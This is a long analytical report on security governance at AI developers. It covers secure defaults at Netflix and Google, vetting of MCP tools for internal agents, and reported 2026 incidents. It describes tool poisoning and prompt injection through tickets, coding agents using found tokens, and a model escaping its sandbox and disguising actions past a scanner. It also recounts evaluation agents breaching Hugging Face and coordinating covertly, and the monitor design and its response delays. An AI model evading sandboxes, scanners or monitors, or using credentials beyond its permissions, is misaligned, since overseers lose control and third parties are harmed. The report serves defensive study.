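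Netflix's best-known claim in the article, reproduced in *The Show Must Go On* (Hasnain, 2021), is that a team could go from an empty project to a production-ready application on the internet, with full login, in a little under ten minutes. This applied to a typical application with "no unusual security complications". The gateway had already removed much of the risk, so Netflix could also shorten the security review. The shorter review and the automated setup together saved developers days or even weeks on each application. A year later, Thomas said that such an application usually needed no manual security review, and he gave much of the credit to the developer productivity group.

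Engineers can put a nearly empty application into production in ten minutes, but in the expenses example they would still have to write the code that handles expenses, including the permissions. If the company waives review at the start, it needs some way to notice when the application later begins to store bank details. Neither Thomas's slides nor the quoted passages give the number of applications that qualified, or compare their security incidents with those of other applications. They are decent evidence that the gateway made launches faster, but they don't show how much safer the applications became.

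Netflix's application security team also reviewed three years of critical flaws to see what the company's paved road could have prevented, according to tl;dr sec's *A Pragmatic Approach for Internal Security Partnerships*. The paved road's login controls could have reduced 20% of the flaws from critical to high risk, and scanning third-party code for vulnerabilities could have prevented or detected 12%. Automation and self-service tools would not have found another 32%. For those, the team relies on long-term partnerships between security staff and product teams.

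Flaws that only people can catch probably make up less than a third of all the flaws developers would introduce without the paved road, because the sample leaves out those the paved road had already prevented. The team also admits that some applications don't use the paved road, and that it has limited visibility of them.

### Flaws that Google's engineers can no longer easily write

Google has published better measurements, mostly for cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in someone else's browser as though it came from a website that person trusts. It happens when a site treats outside text as part of its own code. Developers have known about the problem since the late 1990s, but training and code review have not eliminated it.

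In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern describe how Google dealt with a type of security flaw that arises in the browser. Google's security engineers read the web standards and listed the functions that can turn text into running code. They then changed the compiler, which Google's engineers must run on their code before it ships, to reject code that uses those functions.

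Instead of the forbidden functions, engineers use safe versions from a shared library. These accept only specially marked values, not ordinary text. To make one, an engineer can write the text directly into the program, where no outsider can change it. She can also pass outside text through a tool that removes anything dangerous, or use a template that protects the parts that vary. If none of these works, she can ask a security expert to review her code. An engineer who uses a forbidden function gets an error message immediately, and Google tries to include a suggested fix.

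One of Google's most actively developed products had ten reported flaws of this type in the year before it adopted the library, two in the year of the change, and one in the year after. The few tens of engineers working on its interface took about a year to convert most of the old code. The flaw counts are small and depend partly on how hard people looked. The team was also one of the first to follow the new practices strictly, so it may have been unusually careful in other ways.

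In early 2018 Google made the checks compulsory for all its JavaScript, the main language of web pages. These flaws then made up a steadily smaller share of serious reports from outsiders. Wang and colleagues could not run a controlled experiment on this scale, and they acknowledge that other security measures may have helped. But they also found that a growing share of the remaining flaws came from old code exempt from the checks, even as the amount of that code shrank. This suggests the library made a difference, because a general improvement in security would probably have helped old and new code alike.

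Kern's *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) says that a large application such as Gmail used to have tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year. Dworken and Weichselbaum's *Secure by Design* (2025) reports an average of fewer than one a year over three years, across hundreds of complex applications built on Google's secure frameworks. Google was reporting on its own work in both cases, and the frameworks include many protections besides secure defaults, but such a large drop would be hard to explain without the defaults.

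The compiler check is designed to stop accidents. Wang and colleagues say that an engineer could deliberately get around it, and that Google relies on code reviewers to notice the odd-looking code. They consider this a negligible problem in practice, but even a very successful default still depends partly on people reading each other's work.

### Evidence on central approval

Google's reliability engineers also moved some of their work from reviews to shared frameworks. They used to review each service before agreeing to help run it, according to the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A review took two or three engineers and typically lasted two or three quarters, and Google had too few engineers to meet the demand for reviews. It therefore built frameworks that included much of what the reviewers kept asking for, such as standard monitoring.

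Dworken and Weichselbaum describe a similar change in security at Google, which automated launch reviews for products built on secure frameworks. They say this made launches faster but give no figures. The automation depends on those frameworks, because an automated review can approve a product's login feature only if it can identify the framework that provides it.

The broadest evidence against central approval comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that surveys software workers. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim report on four years of its surveys, with more than 23,000 responses. Teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a manager or a change board, released less often and took longer to get changes into use and to recover from failures. Their changes failed no less often. Forsgren and her co-authors conclude that outside approval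 is worse than no approval process.

The surveys' design does not support such a strong conclusion. The researchers recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the invitation on, so the respondents were not a random sample of the industry. Respondents also estimated their own teams' failure rates. Each survey recorded approval and failures at the same time, so it is difficult to tell which influenced the other. A bank with a fragile old payment system might set up a change board because its changes keep failing. If the board brought the failure rate down to the average, the survey would show a slow team with an average failure rate, and the board would appear to have had no effect.

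A failure rate also gives a small outage the same weight as a disaster. A board that prevented one catastrophe in ten years would be worth having but would barely affect the rate. The surveys are a good reason to doubt that outsiders should sign off on routine changes, especially outsiders who know little about the software. They are much weaker evidence about reviews of rare and very dangerous changes, such as the release of a frontier model.

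### Granting exceptions and ending them

A compulsory default needs a way to grant exceptions, because some legitimate code won't fit it. At Google, engineers request exceptions through the same system they use to review each other's code, and a security expert on a rota responds. The expert first checks that the safe library can't do the job, then checks whether the code is organised so that someone can be confident it is safe, and may ask for changes. If the expert approves the request, the team responsible for the library adds the file to a central list. The compiler reads this list, so an unrecorded exception has no effect.

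Wang and colleagues counted these requests from October 2018 to February 2019, early in the company-wide rollout. They averaged fewer than eight a week in a company with tens of thousands of engineers, and some of the early ones came from a campaign to clean up old code. Experts have since reviewed fewer than 0.1% of JavaScript changes. This is probably the best evidence that secure defaults save review time, since a few experts see only the cases that need them. The saving depends on a good library, because if the safe functions had covered only half of what engineers needed, the experts would have had far too many requests to read properly.

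Google also exempted its existing code automatically whenever it added a check, because working products would otherwise have stopped compiling. By the end of 2020, less than 1% of its more than one million JavaScript files had an exemption, and the number was falling. Wang and colleagues describe no expiry dates. An exemption ends when someone rewrites the code. Google encourages rewrites where the risk has been high, and elsewhere may wait for the old code to disappear as the product develops.

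Waiting takes little effort, but the old code accounted for a growing share of the remaining flaws. With an expiry date, somebody would have to look at an exception again. Kern gives a simple example from cars, where a driver can switch off traction control but it comes back on at the next start. A software company could let an exception lapse after ninety days unless its owner renewed it, and could warn the owner beforehand so that a working product didn't suddenly break.

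An engineer repairing a service in an emergency can't wait for a reviewer. For such cases, Kern describes a "break-glass" mechanism that lets people bypass the normal controls on a live system but leaves a record for others to audit.

Netflix has less need for formal exceptions because its paved road is optional and teams can build something else. This reduces paperwork, but the security team may not know which applications lack the safeguards, or why.

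### Why teams adopt a default or avoid it

If a default is optional, developers need a reason to choose it, and security is often not enough. Netflix says developers liked Wall-E because it got their applications to users sooner. At DocuSign, the electronic signature company, the security team built monitoring into its safe libraries and advertised it as a free extra. tl;dr sec's *Lessons Learned from the DevSecOps Trenches*, a summary of a 2019 panel of security managers, reports that the team started with developers it already knew well. These developers helped find faults before more reluctant teams tried the libraries.

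Dropbox's security engineers made the necessary changes to other teams' code themselves. They found that tools they had thought well designed were quite unpleasant to use.

Replacing conversations with forms was less successful. Snap had developers complete a security questionnaire that gave partly tailored advice, instead of going through a manual review each time, but they wanted to talk to a person and filled it in as quickly as they could. Dropbox's developers hated a similar questionnaire because colleagues couldn't comment and answer together, as they could in a shared document. With a questionnaire, each team still has to do the security work, whereas a gateway does it for them.

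Dropbox had more success with a check that adds a security reviewer to a code change if it finds certain problems. A developer who removes the offending code can go ahead without speaking to anyone. This gives her a good reason to fix the problem herself and leaves the reviewer more time for developers who need something unusual.

Teams can also have good reasons to avoid a default. Thomas mentions a secure storage service at Netflix that failed because it did not solve the problem developers had. He also warns about paved roads beside "steep cliffs", where a team that has to work differently gets little help. An AI developer could easily make this mistake with its research teams, whose work may differ greatly from that of the product engineers the company designed its tools for.

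Chan thinks a security team should offer a solution before it complains about the problem. Early in his time at Netflix, he saw passwords and other secrets written directly into code but did not report them, because developers had no approved place to store them. His team first extended an existing encryption tool to store secrets, then encouraged developers to use it, and only then began reporting the problem more formally. This left known weaknesses in place for a while, which a company with more dangerous secrets might not accept. But if Chan had reported them at once, each team would probably have built its own storage, and the security team would have had many more systems to check.

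### What carries over to AI models

Much of an AI developer's software is ordinary software, and the same defaults can protect it. A gateway can handle login and logging for an agent's tools, much as Wall-E does for a studio application. The imagined developer's ticket agent is allowed to post in only one channel. If the developer enforced that limit outside the model, it would hold whatever the agent did, as long as the agent had no other way to post.

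Google's success against cross-site scripting is harder to repeat for a model's behaviour. Google's engineers could list the dangerous functions in advance, mostly from published standards, and the compiler could detect any line of code that used one. Nobody can list all the sentences a chatbot should never produce. "You don't need to see a doctor about that" is good advice for someone with a paper cut, but might be fatal for someone with chest pain. For many model behaviours, the developer may not know what to look for until a user is harmed.

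The developer can run the chatbot through thousands of test conversations, but this would not create an invariant in Kern's sense, which is a property that always holds. He argues that a large software project cannot guarantee such a property by instructing developers and then looking for their mistakes, because people forget the instructions and reviewers miss flaws. Test conversations have the same limitation, since users will say things that nobody thought to test.

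Google's library works by keeping trusted code apart from untrusted text. The NCSC warned that language models lack this separation, so the same approach may not work for prompt injection, even though prompt injection looks like a better candidate because it resembles cross-site scripting.

Google's reviewers can generally leave an approved framework alone until someone changes it or discovers a new kind of attack. An AI developer, however, can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the application's code, and the new model may answer the same question differently. The gateway's login and logging would work as before, but somebody would have to test the answers again.

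## Approving tools for internal AI agents

The imagined developer's support team is still waiting for its agent, which would post an hourly summary of urgent tickets in staff chat. Simple connections like this one are heavily used inside AI companies. Anthropic engineer David Soria Parra told a 2026 conference that the company's most-used internal tool servers are those for its knowledge base and Slack, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026).

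A platform can standardise some things across all tools, including the ticket agent, such as how they log in and where their records go. Somebody still has to answer the questions specific to this agent, which depend on what customers write in their tickets and who reads the chat channel.

### How an agent finds and uses a tool

Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 and the other major model providers later adopted. Before MCP, teams wrote a separate connection for each pairing of an agent and a system. In the recorded conference talk *Remote MCPs* (AI Engineer, 2025), John Welsh, another Anthropic engineer, describes an integration that works well in one internal service but needs a three-week rewrite before a second service can use it. With MCP, a team builds one connection to a system, and any agent that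 follows the standard can use it.

This wrapper, known as an MCP server, is a program that stands between the agent and the ticket system. The ticket agent would use it as follows:

1. The agent's software connects to the server and asks which tools it offers.
2. The server returns a list. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary English, and the details an agent must supply, such as a date.
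3. The software shows this list to the model along with its task.
4. The model chooses a tool and writes a request. The software sends the request to the server, which fetches the tickets.
5. The tickets come back as text, and the model reads them before deciding what to do next.

One server often offers many tools. *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026), from the internet company Cloudflare, reports 52 tools across four of the company's internal servers. Sierra, which builds AI agents for other companies, found hundreds on the server for GitHub, where its engineers keep their code. Unless a company approves each tool separately, connecting a chat server so that an agent can post summaries may also let the agent read private messages or delete channels.

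### Why a tool's text can mislead an agent

Unlike ordinary software, a model reads the documentation of the services it calls, so an attacker can hide a prompt injection there. Suppose an employee connects a free tool that looks up public holidays. Its description might include a sentence telling agents to attach recent customer tickets to every query. The employee sees only a holiday calendar, but the agent reads the instruction and may obey it. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. In its account of how it governs MCP internally, Microsoft also warns about servers that advertise a safe action and perform a different one.

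A tool's output can mislead an agent too. Even an honest, well-built ticket server can return a ticket that contains a prompt injection.

Descriptions are easier to deal with than output because they stay the same until somebody changes them. A reviewer can approve a description, and the agent's software can compare it with the approved copy at every connection, as Microsoft's does. A reviewer can't approve output in advance when it contains tickets that customers haven't written yet, so the company has to limit the damage that output can do. An agent that can only post to a channel of twelve support staff can mislead at most twelve people, but one bad ticket could do far more damage if the agent can also email customers.

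### Flaws in published tool servers

Anyone can publish an MCP server, and the quality varies greatly. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers that found general security flaws in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. The more servers a company uses, the more likely it is to pick a bad one. If it chose 45 at random, the chance of getting at least one with signs of poisoning would be about 92%. The risk is probably much lower in practice because companies don't choose at random and get many of their servers from well-known suppliers, although an employee who installs the first search result is closer to choosing at random.

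*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested servers running on the public internet in July 2026. Of 640 confirmed servers, Padilla audited 414 and found 68 flaws serious enough to report. Among the audited servers, 91.8% did not use OAuth, a standard way to establish who is calling and what they may do. The confirmed servers offered 687 tools that could run commands on the host machine without access controls.

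The OAuth figure somewhat overstates the problem and is easier to excuse than the finding about commands, because some servers should be open to everyone. Cloudflare, for example, deliberately lets anyone use the server for its public documentation. Servers found by scanning the internet may also be less well protected than those inside company networks.

Padilla also found that 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared within three days, and takes this as a sign that people deploy them quickly without security review. Short experiments and unreliable hosting could also explain it. Either way, a support team shouldn't rely on a server that may disappear within days. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified more than half of 8,401 projects as low-value or abandoned.

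Running a server on an employee's computer doesn't avoid these problems. At the conference where Soria Parra spoke, the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh showed that a malicious website could use tools on a visitor's computer. His demonstration worked on products from Google and Docker, although Docker had said its product was protected.

### The request and its owner

The support team's request starts with an entry in the registry, the company's catalogue of approved tools. At Microsoft, the owner of a server declares what it does, which data it touches, how callers log in, where it runs and who is on call. The platform team chooses the questions on the form once, and the support team answers them for its own tool. It states that the agent reads the text and priority of open tickets, posts to one channel, and never closes a ticket or replies to a customer.

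The named owner should be someone who understands the system. Sierra's gateway engineers discovered this when colleagues asked them to connect services the engineers did not use. The *Sierra MCP Gateway Dev Diary* (2026), which follows the project week by week, reports that they could set up a connection but had no good way to tell whether it worked. In the eleventh week they began appointing "service owners" from the people who knew each service.

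The Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* (2026) explains that Uber has more than 10,000 internal services and uses a language model to write tool descriptions from their existing technical definitions. Service owners choose which tools to expose, and they also have to catch the model's mistakes, which they can correct. Agents act on these descriptions, so a poorly written one could cause trouble even without an attacker. For example, an agent might well use a tool labelled "update ticket" to add a note, and close the ticket by mistake.

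### Checks and sign-off

Microsoft checks a server in two stages before publishing it. It first compares the server's stated tools with the owner's declaration, looks for passwords in the code and out-of-date components, and confirms that login tokens are short-lived. It then tests the server as an agent would use it. These tests include attempts at prompt injection and tool poisoning, and a check that the server contacts only approved addresses.

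A platform team can write nearly all of these tests once. The ticket agent would need a few of its own, such as made-up tickets that contain commands, or a message from a desperate customer who never uses the word "urgent".

Microsoft publishes a server only after completing security, privacy and responsible-AI reviews. It does not say how many servers or reviews there have been, and it describes some of the controls as goals. At Cloudflare, an AI governance team approves an employee's request before the employee builds the server. Uber runs a security scan on every change and examines outside suppliers' servers more strictly than its own. Sierra did a single legal review of the whole gateway.

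Approval applies to a particular version of a tool. The software company Docker ties servers in its catalogue to reviewed code and has an AI reviewer check each proposed update under human supervision. This is a sensible precaution, since *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that half of the servers with several versions in one registry had changed what they advertised. Amazon scans agents' configurations for dangerous combinations of tools.

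### An identity for the agent

Once approved, the ticket agent needs its own identity. If it used the login of the engineer who built it, it could read everything she can, and the logs would record its actions under her name. Sierra runs an agent with a person's identity when that person is actively using it. For scheduled or shared work, Sierra uses a service account, which belongs to a program and has only the permissions the work needs.

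The ticket agent runs every hour whether or not anyone is watching, so it would get a service account. If it used the engineer's login instead, it might stop working when she changed jobs, or it might keep running unnoticed with all her access.

Alex Salazar, who runs the software company Arcade, argues that service accounts let people bypass the limits on their own access. For example, a junior employee who can't open a hospital's tickets could ask about them through an agent that uses a service account. Salazar would allow a request only if both the agent and the user have permission, and would check both permissions on every request.

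That rule works well when someone asks the agent a question. Nobody asks for the hourly summary, so the nearest equivalent is to make sure that everyone in the chat channel that receives it is allowed to see the tickets. The platform could automatically compare the channel's members with those who have access to the tickets, but the support team still has to choose the channel.

### Credentials the agent never holds

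A program usually proves its identity with a token, a string of characters that a service accepts in place of a password. Microsoft's tokens expire quickly and carry only the permissions a task needs, so a thief who copied one would have little time to use it and could not do much with it. The platform can issue the tokens and set their lifetime, but somebody has to decide this tool's permissions, which would be to read open tickets and post to one channel.

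An agent is safer still if it never holds the token for the outside system. In the AI Engineer talk, Welsh describes an internal gateway at Anthropic that works this way. An internal service proves its identity to the gateway, which looks up the stored credentials for the outside system and makes the connection itself. Far fewer programs then handle secrets, but many credentials are in one place, so the gateway probably deserves a more careful review than any tool behind it.

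Sierra's engineers asked coding agents to build tools and check that they worked. When the login was broken, an agent would sometimes use a valid token it found in a local database instead of repairing the login. The agents were trying to finish their assigned task, and may not have treated a rule against stealing credentials as relevant.

### What the gateway can enforce

Microsoft recommends putting every MCP server on a network behind a gateway, similar to the one in front of the film studio's expenses application. The MCP gateway also checks what the caller is allowed to do. For the ticket agent, platform engineers would permit two tools, one that reads open tickets and one that posts a message.

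Uber's platform also lets teams set in advance some of the details that a model would otherwise fill in. For example, the ticket agent's posting tool needs a channel name, and the support team could set it to the channel for urgent tickets. A malicious ticket then could not make the agent post customers' addresses to the whole company. It could still change what the agent writes, such as by making it post a convincing false alarm in the urgent channel without breaking any rule.

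A gateway can inspect content as well. Uber's platform strips personal information from tool outputs. Sierra had a harder problem, because an agent working for one of its customers might copy another customer's confidential procedures. Its gateway works out whose data an agent is reading in three passes:

1. Fixed rules list the customers that the data might concern.
2. A fast model shortens the list.
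3. A slower model picks the customer, if there is one, and judges how sensitive the data is.

If an agent then tries to open sensitive data about a second customer in the same session, the gateway blocks it unless the user approves. The system raises false alarms, as Sierra acknowledges, and presumably misses some cases too.

Withholding data from an agent can be simpler than monitoring what the agent does with it. When a Sierra employee asked for a tool to study how customers used one of its features, the engineers built one that answers questions with a summary, instead of the obvious design of giving agents the full content. A separate model first rewrites each question to make sure it is harmless. The ticket agent could similarly receive a ticket number and a one-line description of the problem, without the customer's name. This would protect privacy well but give less protection against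 prompt injection, since another model would still have to read the original ticket.

Sierra also lets agents use GitHub's ordinary command-line program, because they struggled with GitHub's hundreds of tools and long responses. The program uses a token that can only read certain code. This is a reasonable compromise, but these calls bypass the gateway, so it can't inspect or log them.

### When a person has to confirm

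By default, agents at Microsoft ask a person before they write, delete or change settings. Cloudflare's template for new servers blocks writing unless someone permits it. Akka, another software company, makes every tool read-only until someone grants that tool wider access for a limited time. With defaults like these, the support team would have to ask for permission to post.

Posting a summary is a form of writing, so under a strict rule somebody would have to confirm every summary. The agent would then be nearly useless at three in the morning, when a summary of urgent tickets may matter most. Frequent confirmation also takes a lot of time. Uber's agents run more than 60,000 times a week. If each run needed a one-minute confirmation, Uber would need about 25 people working full time just to confirm them, and those people would soon stop reading what they approved.

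It seems better for agents to ask for confirmation only rarely. A ticket agent, for example, could post to its one channel without confirmation but need it before changing a ticket or contacting a customer. The platform can provide the confirmation button, while the tool's owner and a reviewer decide which actions require it.

The agent must not be able to approve its own requests. At Sierra, users approve access to a second customer's data through a deliberate action outside the agent's session, and the audit log records the approval. Even then, confirmation helps only if the person can judge the request. In the Meta incident, a confirmation request would have given the agent's user a chance to stop the post, but a user who trusted the answer would probably have approved it.

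### Logs and withdrawal

Once an agent is in daily use, people will need to find out what it did. Microsoft gives each tool call an identifier that follows it from the agent through the gateway to the server and back, so investigators can reconstruct the sequence. Microsoft says it is still working towards complete logging. Akka's gateway records the details of every request and its response.

For the ticket agent, a log of every response would duplicate the customers' tickets, including the addresses and occasional passwords in them. Microsoft leaves sensitive content out of its logs by default. The platform can control who may read the logs and how long the company keeps them, but the support team and a privacy reviewer have to decide how much ticket text to record. If they record none, nobody may be able to work out which ticket misled the agent.

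The company must also be able to switch the tool off. Microsoft can do this at the agent's end or at the gateway, and it can stop an agent from making changes while still letting it read. If the ticket agent began posting nonsense, the platform team could block its posts immediately. The owner should decide in advance who will look for urgent tickets while the agent is off, because after six months of summaries the staff may have stopped checking the queue.

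Other tools fall out of use. Microsoft tracks when each server last appeared and gradually retires stale entries. The company should cancel the tool's service account at the same time, or the account will still have access after the tool is retired.

### Central review, self-service or open choice

The developer could send the ticket agent to central review, offer a self-service path for tools that stay within fixed limits, or let employees connect any tool they like.

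| Arrangement | Likely delay | Coverage | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by a central team | Days or weeks, depending on the queue | Every tool that staff submit, including its purpose and audience | Reviewers fall behind, and staff give up or go around them |
| Self-service inside fixed limits | Minutes or hours | Every tool on the platform, for the risks that its rules describe | A tool meets every condition but shows information to the wrong people |
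| Open choice by each employee | None | Whatever the employee thinks to check | An employee installs an unsafe server that looked fine |

These delays are estimates because the companies report more about how long a tool takes to set up than about how long people take to review it.

A central reviewer is best at questions specific to this tool. She might ask why the summary needs customers' names, or notice that outside contractors read the channel. But her time is limited. In AI Engineer's *Gateways are All You Need* (2026), Karan Sampath of Anthropic says that coding agents now let almost any team build an MCP server, which leaves security staff with more requests than they can handle. He wants them to "bless one platform" and let teams build on it. A legal team could then keep improving its contract tool without repeated security reviews. He says that Anthropic's use of MCP grew enormously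 when it did this internally, but gives no figures.

Sampath is right that nobody needs to examine the same login system forty times. But a self-service path needs a rule that sends a change to a person for review if it could let a tool's mistakes reach people outside the company. For example, the legal team might keep the same login system but let its tool email contracts to the other party.

A shared platform can spread quickly, as it did at Sierra. By the project's third week, the gateway connected six services and the engineers had official approval to offer it to the whole company. It now connects 45 services, and 89% of staff use it. Thirty-three people have contributed code, and in July nearly two-thirds of the changes came from people other than the two engineers who owned it. Most of the services were therefore added after the company-wide approval, so the gateway's own controls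 and the engineers' judgement about new tools are very important. The figures are good evidence that employees find the arrangement convenient, but they don't measure how many unsafe tools it stopped.

Cloudflare combines central review with self-service. After the AI governance team approves a request, the employee copies a template that includes logging and secure credential storage, and sets up the MCP server in minutes. Engineers from across the company formed a temporary team to build its MCP servers and other AI tools, according to Thakur, Roe-Meschke and Bhatia in *The AI engineering stack we built internally*. Cloudflare counted 3,683 staff, 60% of the company, using AI coding tools in one month, but this doesn't show how many used any particular server. Cloudflare also sells many of the products it describes, so it has a reason to present the arrangement favourably.

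Letting employees choose their own tools means the person who knows the work can try one at once. That may be fine for an experiment with public data, but it is a poor way to connect an agent to customer tickets. Liu (2026), in *Three Key Operational Patterns You Need to Prevent MCP Horror Stories*, describes a hurried engineer who found a server online that looked right and installed it without review or approval. Cloudflare decided early on that letting employees choose and update servers on their own machines was "a losing game". Its security staff also can't manage servers they don't know about.

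For the ticket agent, self-service approval seems best as long as the summaries contain no personal details and only support staff can read the channel. The platform can check both conditions reasonably well. If the team wants to post to a channel the whole company reads, a reviewer should first ask why.

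## Safety controls for training runs and internal use

AI developers run models that are still in training or were built purely for research, and they often remove the usual safeguards to find out what these models can do. In 2026, several such models accessed outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI has described its own cases in some detail, along with the controls it added afterwards.

### A model that kept trying

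Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. The model could work on its own for very long periods, and OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model behaved in ways that existing tests had missed.

One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's rules instead and submitted them on GitHub. Its sandbox should have prevented this. Earlier models stopped when the sandbox blocked them, but this one spent an hour looking for a way around it and found one. OpenAI quickly closed the submission but could not undo the leak, because other contestants had already read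 it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, though the leak seems to have done no harm.

In another task, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and carried on, telling the user that it was getting around the scanner.

Many safety controls check one action at a time and either block it or ask the user to approve it. A model that works for days can take many steps that each look acceptable but together lead to a result the user would never have approved. It can also learn which actions the controls tend to miss.

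OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks, which it had found models tended not to do. It also built a monitor that follows entire sessions. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it. The user can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This settles doubtful cases quickly, but the user is also waiting for the result and may be tempted to let the model continue without checking carefully.

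Before restoring access, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One of its examples is a command that would have tried to shut down every program on a machine that the model had permission to shut down. "Low severity" seems a generous rating for this command, since only a timeout kept it from running.

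OpenAI gives no figures for this test and acknowledges that the model might not misbehave the same way twice. An uneventful session could mean that the safeguards had worked or that the model happened not to try anything. OpenAI restored limited access anyway, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, its investigators linked unusual activity on the company's network to a break-in at Hugging Face.

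OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software flaws. The agents first used previously unknown flaws in a shared service to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. They also gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

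METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. In its report, published in August on the same day as OpenAI's, METR counted about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. This fits OpenAI's account, in which most agents already had the answer they needed, by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had found it as well. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so breaking into another company's systems did not improve the agents' scores.

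The test was partly to blame, because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded some attempts to probe the surrounding systems, which may have taught the model to try this again.

A reviewer who examined only the sandbox would probably have missed that the task was impossible and that the agent had no acceptable way to stop. OpenAI now wants to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. A platform could flag any task that no model has solved, so that a person can check whether a solution exists.

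Some agents withdrew from the attack, and a few argued against particular tactics or tried to stop other agents from transferring private data. This is mildly encouraging about OpenAI's training, but their actions did little to protect Hugging Face.

### Why nobody stopped it sooner

OpenAI had turned off internet access for many of the jobs involved, but the agents still needed to install ordinary software, so it gave the sandboxes access to a shared package service that downloaded software from the internet and passed it on. This was a sensible default because researchers could install software without opening their sandboxes to the internet or building their own workaround.

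However, the service had the internet access that the agents lacked, and agents on unrelated tasks could leave things there for others to find. A weakness in this one service therefore affected every sandbox that relied on it. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and its restrictions but had not found the flaws the agents used. A company running agents like these has to review every shared service on the assumption that a skilled attacker will work on it for days, even if the service exists only for engineers' convenience.

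OpenAI already monitored many of its largest training runs and most internal use of coding agents, which it considered the riskiest work, but it did not monitor these hacking evaluations. It also ran them without the protections that its customers get. It later found that the standard ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure during the same test. OpenAI had a reason to leave out some of these protections, because a model that refuses to hack can't show how well it hacks. But a monitor that only read what the agents wrote, and alerted someone if they left the sandbox, would not have affected the measurement.

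People had also seen warning signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the package service brought it down. The security team opened an incident, closed one known weakness and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The leaders of that response did not know what the other team had seen in May, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. By 8 July, the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and talk to one another. The alert that led to the discovery came on 19 July.

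The security team's response was reasonable given what it knew, because a service that fails under heavy use looks like an engineering problem. Better isolation would have helped, as would a rule about whom to tell when an agent behaves oddly. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported in September that the company was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

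### Restarting the work one job at a time

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from producing output in research clusters for any job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code. OpenAI said in August that it then reviewed the remaining research jobs, such as training runs and evaluations, one by one to decide whether each could safely resume. Safety and alignment research had priority. By 18 August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments.

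Few companies would attempt central review on this scale in normal times. It made sense here because most jobs can go ahead without a reviewer only if the shared environment is assumed to be safe, and OpenAI could no longer assume that. The one-by-one review was also temporary, because once a job had moved to an environment with stronger controls, it could rely on those controls from then on.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it had made them more urgent. OpenAI was also dealing with Astra's cyber abilities then, so outsiders can't easily tell how much it would have changed for either reason alone.

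OpenAI's new isolation rules are based on the assumption that some barrier will eventually fail. OpenAI designed its network so that breaking into one job or supporting service does not by itself give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when nobody is using them. According to ITHome, the environments where OpenAI trains frontier models are no longer connected to the live internet.

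### What constant monitoring costs

OpenAI's new monitoring works in layers. Small detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a fragment of text). They pass anything suspicious to larger models, which read the monitored model's reasoning and actions. If necessary, an automated investigator examines the full record to work out what the model is trying to do. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which a model at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above uses tools, and for any use of tools by Astra.

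OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the job.

This rule is useful because responders don't have to prove that something has gone wrong. A tired engineer who gets an ambiguous alert at night has a clear instruction, and a researcher who wants the job to continue has to provide the evidence. However, the two deadlines add up to an hour, which is a long time for agents that can act this quickly.

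OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the monitored inference (running a model to produce output), although the figure varies a good deal between jobs. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said customers will not pay for this directly. eWeek expects the extra cost to reduce profits and make it harder for new companies to build frontier models.

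Human readers could not do the same work, because one person spending a minute on each item would need about 29 working weeks just to read the messages and files that METR counted from July. Still, 20% is large enough that a research team could be tempted to ask for an exemption for work that seems harmless.

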